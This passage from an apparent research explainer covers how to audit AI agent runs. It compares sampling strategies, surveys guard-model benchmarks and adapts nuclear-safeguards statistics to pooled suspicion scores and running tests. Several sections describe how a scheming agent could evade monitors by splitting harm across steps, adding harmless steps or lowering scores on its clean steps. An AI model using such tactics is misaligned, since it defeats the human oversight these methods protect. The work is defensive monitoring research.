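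scattered steps: 1 − 0.96⁵ − 5 × 0.04 × 0.96⁴ = 1.5%

whole trajectories: 0.05 × (1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) = 5.0%

Whole-trajectory audits lose almost nothing, because they usually find four harmful steps anyway. Scattering loses more than nine-tenths of its detection probability, and even the 1.5% assumes that somebody puts the two findings side by side. If different people read the two steps and never compare notes, the attack escapes. Reading exactly one step per run, the best plan a moment ago, now catches nothing at all. With these numbers, scattering only catches up once the budget covers about 23% of all steps. (An automatic monitor that scores every step can add up its scores, which is a different method and has its own section below.)

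### The cost of context

An auditor may not recognise a step that proves the attack without reading what led up to it. Let c be the number of steps the auditor has to read to judge one step, counting the step itself. The same budget then lets the auditor judge only a share f/c of the steps. If c = 4, scattering catches the five-step attack with probability 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ = 4.9%, slightly less than the 5.0% from auditing whole trajectories, even though recognising one step is still enough to catch the attack.

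For small budgets, the two plans are equally effective when c is about kd/(1 − (1 − d)ᵏ). This is the average number of harmful steps that an auditor recognises in a full reading, given that they recognise at least one.

| Harmful steps in the attack | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

When audits need a lot of context, scattering is therefore the better plan only if the attack has many harmful steps and each is easy to recognise. When d = 0.1, almost any need for context makes scattering the worse plan.

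Four steps of context may be optimistic. An auditor who reads everything up to a randomly chosen step of a 20-step run reads 10.5 steps on average, which would reduce the detection probability from 18.5% to 1.9%. The loss comes from context that the auditor has to go through but only skims, since the calculation assumes that the auditor notices no harm there. An auditor who reads the surrounding steps as carefully as the chosen one is in effect auditing short segments, and the detection probability returns to 18.5% when the harmful steps are far enough apart to fall in different segments.

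### What a single step gives away

The formulas treat d as known, but in practice it depends on the kind of harm and on what the auditor reads along with the step. Most of the evidence comes from automatic monitors rather than human auditors. It also mixes accidents, attacks by outsiders and the agent's own hidden aims, which may not be equally easy to detect.

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. The payment step looks correct on its own, and an auditor would see the problem only by comparing it with the original request.

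Sometimes the information needed to judge a step is not in the conversation. Jiao and Anderson took pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions, where only the description of the tool the agent called was different. They gave both versions to three guard models, which are trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards did no better than chance at giving the unsafe version the higher score, although they got more than 70% of pairs right when one version contained openly harmful content. However, a simple readout of the guards' internal activations ordered up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. A person auditing a step would likewise need the tool's documentation, which adds to the work of providing context.

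The most direct test of step-by-step judgement looks at accidental harm. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet across 40 simulated office and technical tasks. In a typical failure, the agent takes steps that each look like part of the job. It looks up customer records, reads some emails, saves what it needs in a working file and then sends the team a summary with raw customer data in it.

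They compared several monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without. One monitor, the smaller model Claude Haiku, judged each step without seeing earlier ones. It caught 20 of the 38 violations (52.6%) and raised false alarms on 13 of the 34 safe runs (38.2%). When it also saw the three most recent actions, it flagged more runs of both kinds, catching 22 violations (57.9%) and raising 16 false alarms (47.1%).

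Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor tracks three facts about the run: the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels. The monitor uses 285 earlier runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another in each category of task, and it raises an alarm when a violation within the next few steps looks likely enough. It caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, with 4 false alarms (11.8%).

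Much of the apparent gain from following the whole record could come from knowing the type of task. In the full data, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without reading any steps, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) with false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). That is about as good as the monitor. The labels also favour the monitor because both rely on the same three facts. An email sent after the agent has read sensitive data is labelled a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first, so some of Haiku's misses may have been correct judgements. The results still show that the step-by-step judge performed poorly, flagging safe runs almost as often as bad ones. They also suggest that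 auditors can use the type of task to decide where to look before reading anything.

A step judge can do much better if it gets the whole record up to that step. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model of about 4 billion parameters to judge both finished trajectories and an agent's next action. When judging a next action, the model gets the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far. Its training data included pairs of trajectories that are identical up to one decision and then split into a safe and an unsafe version, so it had to learn from the decision itself. Most of the harm comes from instructions that outsiders plant in the agent's inputs or from users' harmful requests. The table gives the share of correct judgements, averaged over three collections of trajectories and two collections of single actions.

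| Model | Finished trajectories | Next action, with the record so far |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 74.1% | 52.5% |

The first three models do about equally well on both jobs, so a single action need not be harder to judge than a whole run, provided the judge has read everything before it. The columns use different test cases, so a difference of two or three points between them means little. The results for the specialised guards in the lower half show that a guard that is good at one job may not be good at the other. In a separate comparison, AgentDoG flagged 98.8% of unsafe actions but also 73.5% of safe ones, while TS-Guard flagged 74.7% of unsafe actions and only 5.6% of safe ones.

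Zheng and colleagues also found that adding labelled partial trajectories to the training data raised accuracy on whole trajectories from 80.4% to 83.8%. When they used StepGuard to block actions in live tests, it reduced the success rate of planted instructions by 77% on average and the agents' useful work by 2.8 points. In tests with openly harmful requests, the agents' completion of legitimate tasks fell more, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

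### Judging a trajectory before it ends

An auditor who checks a step during a run can read only what came before it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the lack of later steps hurts the detection of accidental harm. In its 596 trajectories, which average 24 steps, nobody attacks the agent, but it may, for example, send private notes to the wrong contact because it skipped a confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at telling safe from unsafe runs when it saw whole runs. This score is the average of F1 for the two classes, where F1 combines the share of cases that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right. When Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run off just after its first risky action, the best model scored only 64.4, and the models mostly erred towards calling runs safe. The models could see the risky action in all of these shortened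 runs, but the importance of such an action often becomes clear only from later steps.

Guards also catch more attacks from outside when they see more of the trajectory. *JANUS* (2026) tests a guard that sees the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a trajectory. The average attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 17.5%, 12.1% and 7.2%. In *ActBench* (2026), AgentDoG checked 300 malicious cases after every step. It had caught 11.0% of them at the first step, 26.3% by the eighth and 50.7% by the twelfth, but it never caught 133 of them.

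*PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing the case of an agent with a hidden aim. It contains 1,000 short trajectories in matched pairs. Both trajectories in a pair involve the same task, but in one the actor is preparing to do something unethical. In one case, an admissions official publishes criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses which applicants would suit which faculty members, all to select candidates chosen beforehand. The judge sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one, and each of those steps is defensible on its own.

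Human judges reached an F1 of 0.907 (excluding a few who did very badly), compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.2 for the guard models. Since half of the cases are unethical, flagging everything would score 0.667, so GPT-5.4's margin is smaller than it looks. At a realistic share of bad cases, its flags were all correct, but it missed 31% of the unethical trajectories. Most of the openly available models did much worse when given only the first 40% of the preparatory steps. Gemma3-27B, the best of them, fell from 0.84 to about 0.26. Models that reason before answering had two common reasons for misses, one of which was that they cleared the steps one at a time and never considered them together, as a scattered audit also does. The trajectories are synthetic and have at most ten steps, however, so the results don't show how well people would do on a run of several hundred.

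*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is one apparent exception to the rule that early judgements are weak. It trained a guard that carries a compact summary of the run from step to step. On Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the guard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, 3.63 steps ahead on average. On a collection of data leaks, credential abuse and planted instructions, it did so in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. The lower figure is probably the better guide to performance on new tasks, because the guard reads the task instruction, and in the first dataset the type of task largely reveals whether a run is unsafe.

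### Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a monitor chooses which step to audit, it has to choose the right one. An auditor who has read a whole trajectory and concluded that something went wrong also needs to know at which step. Researchers have studied how to locate the faulty step mainly for ordinary failures, in which an agent gives a wrong answer and nobody is hiding anything.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the step to look for as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, because they often had to check sources outside the log, such as the websites an agent had visited.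 They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job, using three methods. In the first, the model received the whole log at once. In the second, it received one step at a time until it found a mistake. In the third, it received the whole log, chose the half it thought contained the mistake, and repeated this with the chosen half until one step remained. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier than naming the step because the same agent may act many times in a run.

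Models have improved since. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step in 38.8% of the logs from automatically designed systems and 18.9% of those from a hand-built system. A search that follows how later steps depend on earlier ones raised these rates to 46.0% and 29.1%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a single early step among hundreds may cause a run to fail, and that language models become unreliable judges of runs that long.

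The results for accidental harm are similar. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best models scored about 60 out of 100 at locating risky steps, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. No model scored above 38 when it also had to identify the exact type of mistake. Trained human judges scored 89.6 and 73.2 on the same two tasks. A model's judgment that a trajectory is bad is therefore right much more often than its judgment of which step is bad, and an auditor who checks only the step it flags may find nothing and end the audit.

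The same can happen with deliberate harm. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built 9,429 synthetic coding trajectories and marked the first harmful step in each bad one. A guard with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the bad trajectories, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps before the harm began. An auditor who read only the flagged step would usually have cleared a trajectory that the guard had rightly flagged. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari (2026) labelled all 71,024 steps in a set of synthetic trajectories. Some contained planted instructions, and others were harmless but hard to recognise as harmless. The language model that screened the data misjudged these hard harmless trajectories.

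These numbers should not be used directly as values of d in the formulas. A mistake in a web search can be harder to spot than a stolen password, and an agent that expects an audit may choose steps that are harder to spot than any accident. An organisation has to estimate d for its own agents and auditors, as a later section discusses.

### Choosing what to read

The choice comes down to whether one step is proof, how much context it needs and whether there is time to wait.

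If a single step proves the harm and makes sense on its own, as with a password sent to a stranger, the auditor should scatter the checks evenly over the runs. If the step is proof only in context, the auditor can compare D, the chance that a full reading of a bad trajectory catches the attack, with kd/c. Scattering catches at most kfd/c of attacks and full readings catch fD, so full readings are at least as good whenever D ≥ kd/c. With five harmful steps, d = 0.8 and c = 2, kd/c is 2. D cannot exceed 1, so scattering catches far more attacks when the budget is small. With c = 10.5, kd/c is 0.38, and full readings are better if they catch more than 38% of the bad trajectories they cover. D can be well above what the formula with d would suggest if the auditor recognises the pattern as a whole, and well below it if the trajectory is so long that the auditor loses concentration.

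When a single step can look suspicious without proving an attack, a mixed plan often catches more attacks than reading only scattered steps or only whole trajectories. The auditor reads scattered steps and opens the whole trajectory when one looks suspicious. With 20-step runs, a first reader who finds a share a of harmless steps suspicious uses 1 + 20a step-readings per check, so false alarms use up the budget just as reading context does. In the five-step attack where the auditor has to see two steps together, if a harmful step looks suspicious 80% of the time and a is 2%, the mixed plan catches 13.5% of attacks, compared with 1.5% for scattered steps and 5.0% for whole trajectories. If a is 15%, the mixed plan catches 4.9%, slightly less than whole trajectories. A person with TS-Guard's error rates would still do better with the mixed plan, catching about 8.5%, but one with AgentDoG's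 would use nearly the whole budget on false alarms.

When the harm can be undone, it is usually better to wait until the run has finished before auditing it, since the later steps often show what the earlier ones were for. When the harm can't be undone, someone has to judge the step before it takes effect, using only the record so far. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, so the budget may be large enough to check them all. In the 1,000 runs of 20 steps, that would mean 160 checks. If each check required reading four steps, the checks would use 640 of the 1,000 step-readings in the budget and leave 360 for everything else. If each required reading the run from the beginning, they would need about 1,680, which exceeds the budget, and the auditors would have to choose which irreversible actions to let through unread.

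## Adding up weak suspicion over many steps

The simplest way to use a monitor's suspicion scores is to flag each step whose score exceeds a threshold. If every step of an attack scores only slightly higher than normal work, this method may flag none of them, even though a run with so many slightly odd steps would be very unusual. A pooled test makes one decision from the combined scores of many steps, most simply by adding them up.

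Research on nuclear safeguards has compared the two approaches since the 1970s, for the thefts in small portions described earlier.

### Material accounting

Inspectors can't watch every gram in a plant, so they check whether the quantities add up. They measure the material at the start of a period, add what comes in and subtract what goes out. The result is what the plant should contain at the end, and they compare it with what they actually find. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, call the difference material unaccounted for:

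material unaccounted for = starting inventory + net inflow − ending inventory

If nobody took anything and every measurement were exact, the difference would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors need a threshold for raising an alarm. *Strategic Analysis for Safeguards Systems* (Goldman, 1984), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the tradeoff in setting it. A low threshold is expensive because after an alarm the plant may have to recheck its records, search for the missing material or even shut down, but a high threshold lets thefts go undetected. By convention, inspectors accepted any difference that measurement error alone could explain at the 95% level, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

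If the error in the balance follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this puts the threshold at 1.645σ. When somebody has taken an amount M, the detection probability is

Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A theft of 1.645σ sets off the alarm half the time, and a theft of 3.29σ sets it off 95% of the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency wants to be able to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days, according to *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010). To do that with 95% probability from a single balance, inspectors would need a σ of at most 8/3.29 = 2.4 kg.

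Goldman also reports the criticism that this convention, borrowed from quality control, takes no account of an intelligent thief.

### One balance or twelve

Avenhaus and Frick (1974) proved in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* that one balance for the whole year is always more likely to detect a thief who can spread his theft over the year than any larger number of separate balances, such as monthly ones. The result assumes that the thief takes a total of M over the year and divides it among the periods as he likes. The inspector chooses a threshold for each balance, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the year must not exceed a fixed limit. The model also assumes that measurement errors are independent.

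Avenhaus and Frick used data from a realistic plant, where the standard deviation of the yearly balance is about 8 kg. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the yearly threshold is 1.645 × 8 ≈ 13 kg. The inspector detects a theft of 32 kg with probability 99%.

Now suppose the inspector draws up twelve monthly balances and the thief takes 2.7 kg each month. To keep the yearly false alarm rate at 5%, the inspector can allow each monthly test a false alarm rate of only 1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.43%. The standard deviation of a monthly balance is about 2.3 kg, so the monthly threshold is 2.63 × 2.3 = 6.1 kg, more than twice the monthly theft. The chance of an alarm is about 7% in each month and 58% over the year.

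The yearly balance detects theft better because the thefts add up while the measurement errors partly cancel. Over twelve months the total theft grows twelvefold, but the standard deviation of the error grows only by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Under some further assumptions, Avenhaus and Frick showed that as the number of separate balances increases, their detection probability falls to the false alarm rate, which is no better than chance.

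With a yearly balance, nobody learns of a theft until the year is over. Avenhaus and Frick therefore suggest fixing a minimum detection probability and then using as many balances as that minimum allows. This compromise matters more when an agent is still working.

### Why the sum is the auditor's best test

Avenhaus and Frick compared the yearly balance only with separate tests. An inspector could also combine the monthly figures in other ways, for example by giving more weight to the most accurate ones. Avenhaus and Zamir describe a game in which the inspector may use any test.

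The plant operator needs a critical amount of material; less is useless to him, and more brings no further gain. He decides at the start whether to take it and how to split it over n periods. The inspector sees all n balances and decides once, at the end, whether to raise an alarm. A successful theft gives the operator a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1. Both lose something if there is an alarm, whether or not there was a theft, so the game is not zero-sum.

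Avenhaus and Zamir solve it by first setting the payoffs aside. For a fixed false alarm rate, they define an auxiliary zero-sum game in which the inspector chooses a test to maximize the detection probability and the operator chooses a split to minimize it. When the errors are normally distributed, the inspector's best test raises an alarm if the sum of the balances is large enough. For a 5% false alarm rate, the detection probability is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where σ is now the standard deviation of the sum.

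The reason is easiest to see when the errors are independent and equally large. The sum contains the whole theft however the operator splits it, so every split does equally well against a test of the sum. If he splits it evenly, the inspector has no better test than the sum. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the most powerful test against a known alternative compares how likely the data are under theft and under honesty. For an even split, this comparison depends only on the sum of the balances. The sum test and the even split therefore form an equilibrium.

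If some periods have larger errors than others, the operator's best strategy is to split the theft across periods in proportion to their error variance. The inspector should still use the plain sum, even though statisticians usually give less weight to noisy measurements. Suppose the critical amount is 4 and there are ten periods, five with an error variance of 1 and five with a variance of 3. The plain sum has a variance of 20 and detects the theft with probability Φ(4/√20 − 1.645) = 23%. If the inspector divided each balance by its variance, the operator could take everything in the noisy periods, and the detection probability would fall to 13%.

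The auxiliary game is useful to an auditor because its solution does not depend on what the agent gains or loses. Those payoffs affect only the false alarm rate the auditor should choose, so the auditor can adopt the sum test before anyone has estimated them.

### Ten suspicion scores

Suppose an agent's run has ten steps and the monitor's scores for harmless steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the scores by a total of 4, which the agent can divide among the steps in any way. The auditor accepts a false alarm on 5% of harmless runs.

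The sum of ten scores has a standard deviation of √10 = 3.16, so the pooled test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 1.645 × 3.16 = 5.2. If an attack adds a total of 4 to the scores, the test detects it with probability Φ(4/3.16 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.38) = 35%, whether the agent spreads the 4 over all ten steps or puts it in one.

Testing each of the ten steps separately with an overall false alarm rate of 5% requires a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.51% per step, which means a threshold of 2.57. If the agent raises every score by 0.4, each step exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(0.4 − 2.57) = 1.5%, and at least one does so with probability 14%. If the agent puts the total increase of 4 into one step, that step exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(4 − 2.57) = 92%, and chance alarms on the other steps raise the probability of at least one alarm to 93%.

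| Number of steps that share the signal equally | Sum | Separate step tests | Both, with half the false alarm allowance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 93% | 90% |
| 2 | 35% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 35% | 32% | 36% |
| 5 | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 14% | 28% |

Against an agent that knows the test, separate tests guarantee only a 14% chance of detection, because the agent's best response is to spread the signal evenly. Summing the scores guarantees 35%. But if the auditor expects a single large step, such as an email that sends out a password, adding nine irrelevant scores to the one that matters loses most of the detection probability. The sum is safer when the agent can divide the harm freely, as with a running total, and separate tests are better when some step has to be conspicuous.

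A detection probability of 35% sounds low, but the budget has to be taken into account. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 steps each, auditors who read 50 whole trajectories at random open a given bad one 5% of the time. If they use the budget on runs with unusually high sums, at a false alarm rate of 5%, they open a bad run with a total signal of 4 about 23% of the time. (The figure is lower than 35% because twenty scores contain more noise than ten.)

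The 5% false alarm rate is only a convention, and Avenhaus and Zamir show how the payoffs could determine the rate instead. Suppose the agent gains 1 from an undetected attack, loses 1 if caught and loses 0.2 from a false alarm. With detection probability D and false alarm rate α, the expected payoff is 1 − 2D from attacking and −0.2α from complying. The two are equal when D = 0.5 + 0.1α. In the ten-step example, the sum test meets this condition at a false alarm rate of about 11%, where it detects 51% of attacks. Separate tests need a false alarm rate of about 27% to meet it. An auditor who wants to deter the attack would therefore stop more than twice as many harmless runs with separate tests as with the sum test.

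### Tests between the sum and the maximum

Testing each step separately against a common threshold is equivalent to testing only the highest score, which statisticians call a maximum test. Statisticians, like the auditor, often don't know whether a signal is dense (spread over many measurements) or sparse (confined to a few). For this reason, Yan, Zhao and Feng (2025) combine a sum test and a maximum test in *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters*. In their simulations, the combination worked well across a wide range of sparsity.

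The simplest way to combine the two tests is to run both and split the false alarm allowance between them. With 2.5% for each, the overall false alarm rate cannot exceed 5%, and the detection probability is at least that of the better test at 2.5%. The last column of the table shows the result. Compared with using the sum alone, the detection probability is 7 percentage points lower when the agent spreads the signal evenly and 55 points higher when the whole signal is in one step.

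The auditor can divide the allowance unequally. With 4% for the sum and 1% for the step tests, the auditor detects at least 31% of attacks however the agent splits the signal, and at least 82% of those confined to one step. This is a good default for an auditor who mainly worries about agents that adapt but also wants to catch a blatant step.

The two tests complement each other because the sum depends on many moderate scores, while the maximum depends on a few extreme ones. In large samples, the sum and the maximum become nearly independent. *A Note on the Finite-Exceedance Dependence Principle for Sum-Maximum Asymptotic Independence* (Shi, 2026) gives a general way to prove this even when the scores depend on each other. The method is to remove the extreme scores, along with any others that depend on them, and check that the sum hardly changes. Having only a few dependent scores does not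 guarantee this, because those few may contain much of the total variation. Independence makes almost no difference to the thresholds, since it would raise the allowance for each test only from 2.5% to 2.53%.

With thousands of scores, an attack can be too sparse for the sum and too weak for the maximum. Higher criticism is a test for this middle range. John Tukey, the American statistician who named it, explained the idea with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's statistic measures how far the observed share is from the expected share, in standard deviations:

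√250 × (11/250 − 0.05)/√(0.05 × 0.95) = −0.43

A value of 2 or more would suggest that at least some of the results reflect real effects. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from one significance level to many. For suspicion scores, the auditor first converts each score into a p-value, the chance that a harmless step would score at least as high. The auditor then sorts the p-values and, at each one, compares the share of scores at least that extreme with the share expected by chance. The test statistic is the largest standardised excess, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance how strong the harmful scores are.

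Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 were higher than normal by about two standard deviations. In 100 repetitions, higher criticism clearly separated these samples from pure noise. By the formulas above, the sum would detect this signal 65% of the time and the maximum 43%. The evidence is stronger far above the harmful scores' average of 2.04 than around it. Above that average, the signal adds about 480 scores to the 20,900 or so expected by chance, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations of the count. Above twice that level, it adds only 21 scores to the 23 expected by chance, but the excess is 4.3 standard deviations.

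Which test works best depends on the number of harmful scores. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, studied this in a regression model, where the pooled test adds up squared effects. The pooled test is close to the best possible when the number of real effects is at least the square root of the number of possible effects, and the maximum test is best when it is at most the fourth root. With 10,000 scores, these boundaries would be 100 and 10 harmful scores. Between them, both tests can fail where higher criticism succeeds.

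These results are for very large samples, and Donoho and Jin left open how well their theory describes small ones. A run of a few dozen steps is probably too short for higher criticism to have much advantage over using the sum and the maximum together. Higher criticism is more promising when the auditor pools scores from many tasks.

The alarm threshold also depends on the version of the test. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) gives simulated thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate with 1,000 scores. The threshold is 4.77 for the original statistic and 3.17 for a version that ignores p-values below 1/1,000. The original has a higher threshold because a single tiny p-value often makes it large by chance.

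### Where suspicion differs from plutonium

Splitting an attack into smaller steps can change its total suspicion score, whereas a thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg missing however he divides it. For example, a monitor may give one large transfer of data a score of 4, but give ten small transfers a score of 0.1 each. The total is then 1 instead of 4, and adding up the scores detects the attack only 9% of the time. The guarantee of 35% holds only if splitting the harm leaves the total score unchanged, which an organisation would have to test with its own monitor. Splitting can also raise the total if every extra step needs its own odd-looking preparation.

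Adding up scores also can't reveal a pattern that no single score reflects. If a monitor judges each step alone, opening customer records and later emailing them may each score zero, so their total is also zero. Showing the monitor the earlier steps helps, but scores based on the same earlier steps are likely to share mistakes.

Errors shared across steps make the sum less reliable because they do not cancel out. Suppose the ten scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the monitor rates some kinds of task as more suspicious at every step. The variance of the sum rises from 10 to 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28. If the auditor keeps the old threshold of 5.2, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 16%. If the auditor raises the threshold to bring that rate back to 5%, the detection probability is 19%, compared with 35% for independent scores. Comparing each run with harmless runs of the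 same type of task should remove part of the problem.

Nuclear balances are also correlated, but often in a way that helps the inspector. The inventory at the end of one month is also the inventory at the start of the next. If the inspector overstates it, one balance comes out too low and the next too high, and the error disappears from the sum. Suspicion scores have no shared inventory, so their errors don't cancel in this way. Even in nuclear accounting, strong negative correlation can create a further equilibrium. Avenhaus and Zamir found one in a game with two periods of very unequal accuracy, where the operator takes everything in the less accurate period. Some measurement errors are also systematic, such as those from a badly calibrated scale. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) compares yearly and more frequent tests, accounting for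 random and systematic errors and for uncertainty about the correlations.

Suspicion scores are often far from normally distributed too. A monitor that rates steps from 0 to 100 may score almost all of them near zero but a few harmless ones very high, and one such step can dominate the sum. Higher criticism does not depend on normally distributed scores. Cai and Wu (2012) proved in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that it remains optimal for a much wider class of sparse signals, but as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out, their result still assumes that the distribution of harmless scores is known.

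A wrong assumption about that distribution can make evidence look much stronger than it is. In their review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. When they assumed that the scores were normally distributed, the p-value was about 0.00005. When they estimated the p-value by randomly shuffling the data instead, it was about 0.01, or 200 times as large.

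An auditor can avoid most of these assumptions by setting the threshold from whole runs. The auditor computes the sum for 1,000 runs that there is good reason to think are harmless, and sets the threshold so that 50 of them exceed it. This gives a false alarm rate of about 5%, however the scores are distributed and however strongly they are correlated within a run. The runs have to stay intact, because shuffling steps between them would destroy the correlation that the threshold has to allow for. The sum may still not be the best possible test, and the method works only while new runs resemble the old ones.

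An agent may also be able to offset the suspicion its harmful steps raise by making its harmless steps look cleaner than usual. The operator in the nuclear model can't do this, because it chooses only how much to take in each period and the amount can't be negative. Suppose one step carries the whole signal of 4 and the other nine each score 0.2 lower than normal. The total signal falls to 2.2, and the probability that a test of the sum detects the attack falls from 35% to 17%. A separate test of the harmful step is unaffected. The auditor can limit this offsetting by counting every below-average score as average. With a recalculated threshold, this lowers the detection probability for an evenly spread attack only from 35% to about 31%.

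The length of the run matters for the same reason. If a run has 40 steps instead of ten and the total signal is still 4, the sum detects it only 16% of the time, because the 30 extra scores add noise. If the whole signal is in one step, separate tests still detect it 85% of the time. An agent that can freely add harmless steps can therefore weaken the sum more than the separate tests. The auditor should add up only the scores of steps that could contribute to the harm, such as those that touch customer data or send something outside the company.

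Avenhaus and Zamir mention a variant of their problem in which the operator reports the data and may falsify them, so the inspector has to check some figures with independent measurements. A suspicion score that relies on the agent's own account of its work has the same weakness, so the auditor should compare a random sample of those accounts with logs of what the tools did.

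## Deciding while the agent is still working

A sum of suspicion scores is most likely to detect an attack once the run is over, but by then the agent may have done the damage. In the earlier example of ten scores and a total signal of 4, the sum detects the attack 35% of the time. If the agent spreads the signal evenly, half of it has arrived after five steps, and a test of the first five scores detects the attack with probability Φ(2/√5 − 1.645) = 23%. If the harm becomes irreversible at the sixth step, the five-score test is still the better choice, because the ten-score test can't be run until four steps after the harm.

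The auditor usually doesn't know when the harm will come, and testing after every step increases the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless run sets off at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Checks on a running total overlap, so their combined rate rises more slowly, but still well above 5%. Lowering the rate of each check, as with the monthly balances, only works if the auditor knows the number of checks beforehand, and nobody knows how many steps an agent will take.

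### A running measure of evidence

Suppose a monitor flags 1 step in 11 in honest runs and 3 steps in 11 in harmful runs, and the flags are independent. The auditor can measure the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observations in a harmful run divided by their probability in an honest one. A flag is (3/11)/(1/11) = 3 times as probable in a harmful run, and a step without a flag is (8/11)/(10/11) = 0.8 times as probable. The ratio starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3 after each flag and by 0.8 after each step without one. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 20.

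Three flags in a row bring the evidence to 27, which is enough. Three flags and two quiet steps bring it to only 27 × 0.64 = 17.3, so it takes a fourth flag, which raises it to 52.

The threshold of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however long the run lasts. In an honest run, the average multiplier is 1/11 × 3 + 10/11 × 0.8 = 1, so the expected next value of the evidence always equals its current value. A quantity with this property that starts at 1 and never becomes negative is a test martingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler who enters a fair casino with 1 coin and cannot borrow. Suppose the gambler plans to leave on reaching 20 coins. If the chance of getting there were above 1 in 20, the gambler would leave with more than 1 coin on average, which is impossible in a fair casino. Ville's inequality is the general result that the chance of a test martingale ever reaching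 1/α is at most α.

The auditor can therefore look at the evidence after every step and stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that the limit also holds when the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to examine next.

This freedom comes with some loss of detection. The table compares the running test with a single test that is applied at the end of a 20-step run and raises an alarm if the monitor flagged at least five steps.

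| | False alarms in honest runs | Harmful runs caught by step 10 | Harmful runs caught by step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running test, alarm at 20 | 1.9% | 29% | 55% |
| Running test, alarm at 10 | 4.5% | 36% | 67% |
| One test at the end | 3.0% | 0% | 67% |

With the alarm threshold at 20, the running test's false-alarm rate is less than half the 5% limit, because Ville's inequality covers runs of any length. An auditor who knows that runs stop at 20 steps can lower the threshold to 10 and keep the rate below 5%. The running test then catches as many harmful runs as the final test, with slightly more false alarms, and it catches more than half of them by the midpoint.

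### What the auditor has to know about the opponent

The limit on false alarms depends only on honest runs. It holds even if flags aren't independent, as long as the chance of a flag in an honest run is never above 1 in 11, whatever happened before. The 3 in 11 is a guess about the opponent, and a wrong guess makes the test slower but doesn't cause more false alarms.

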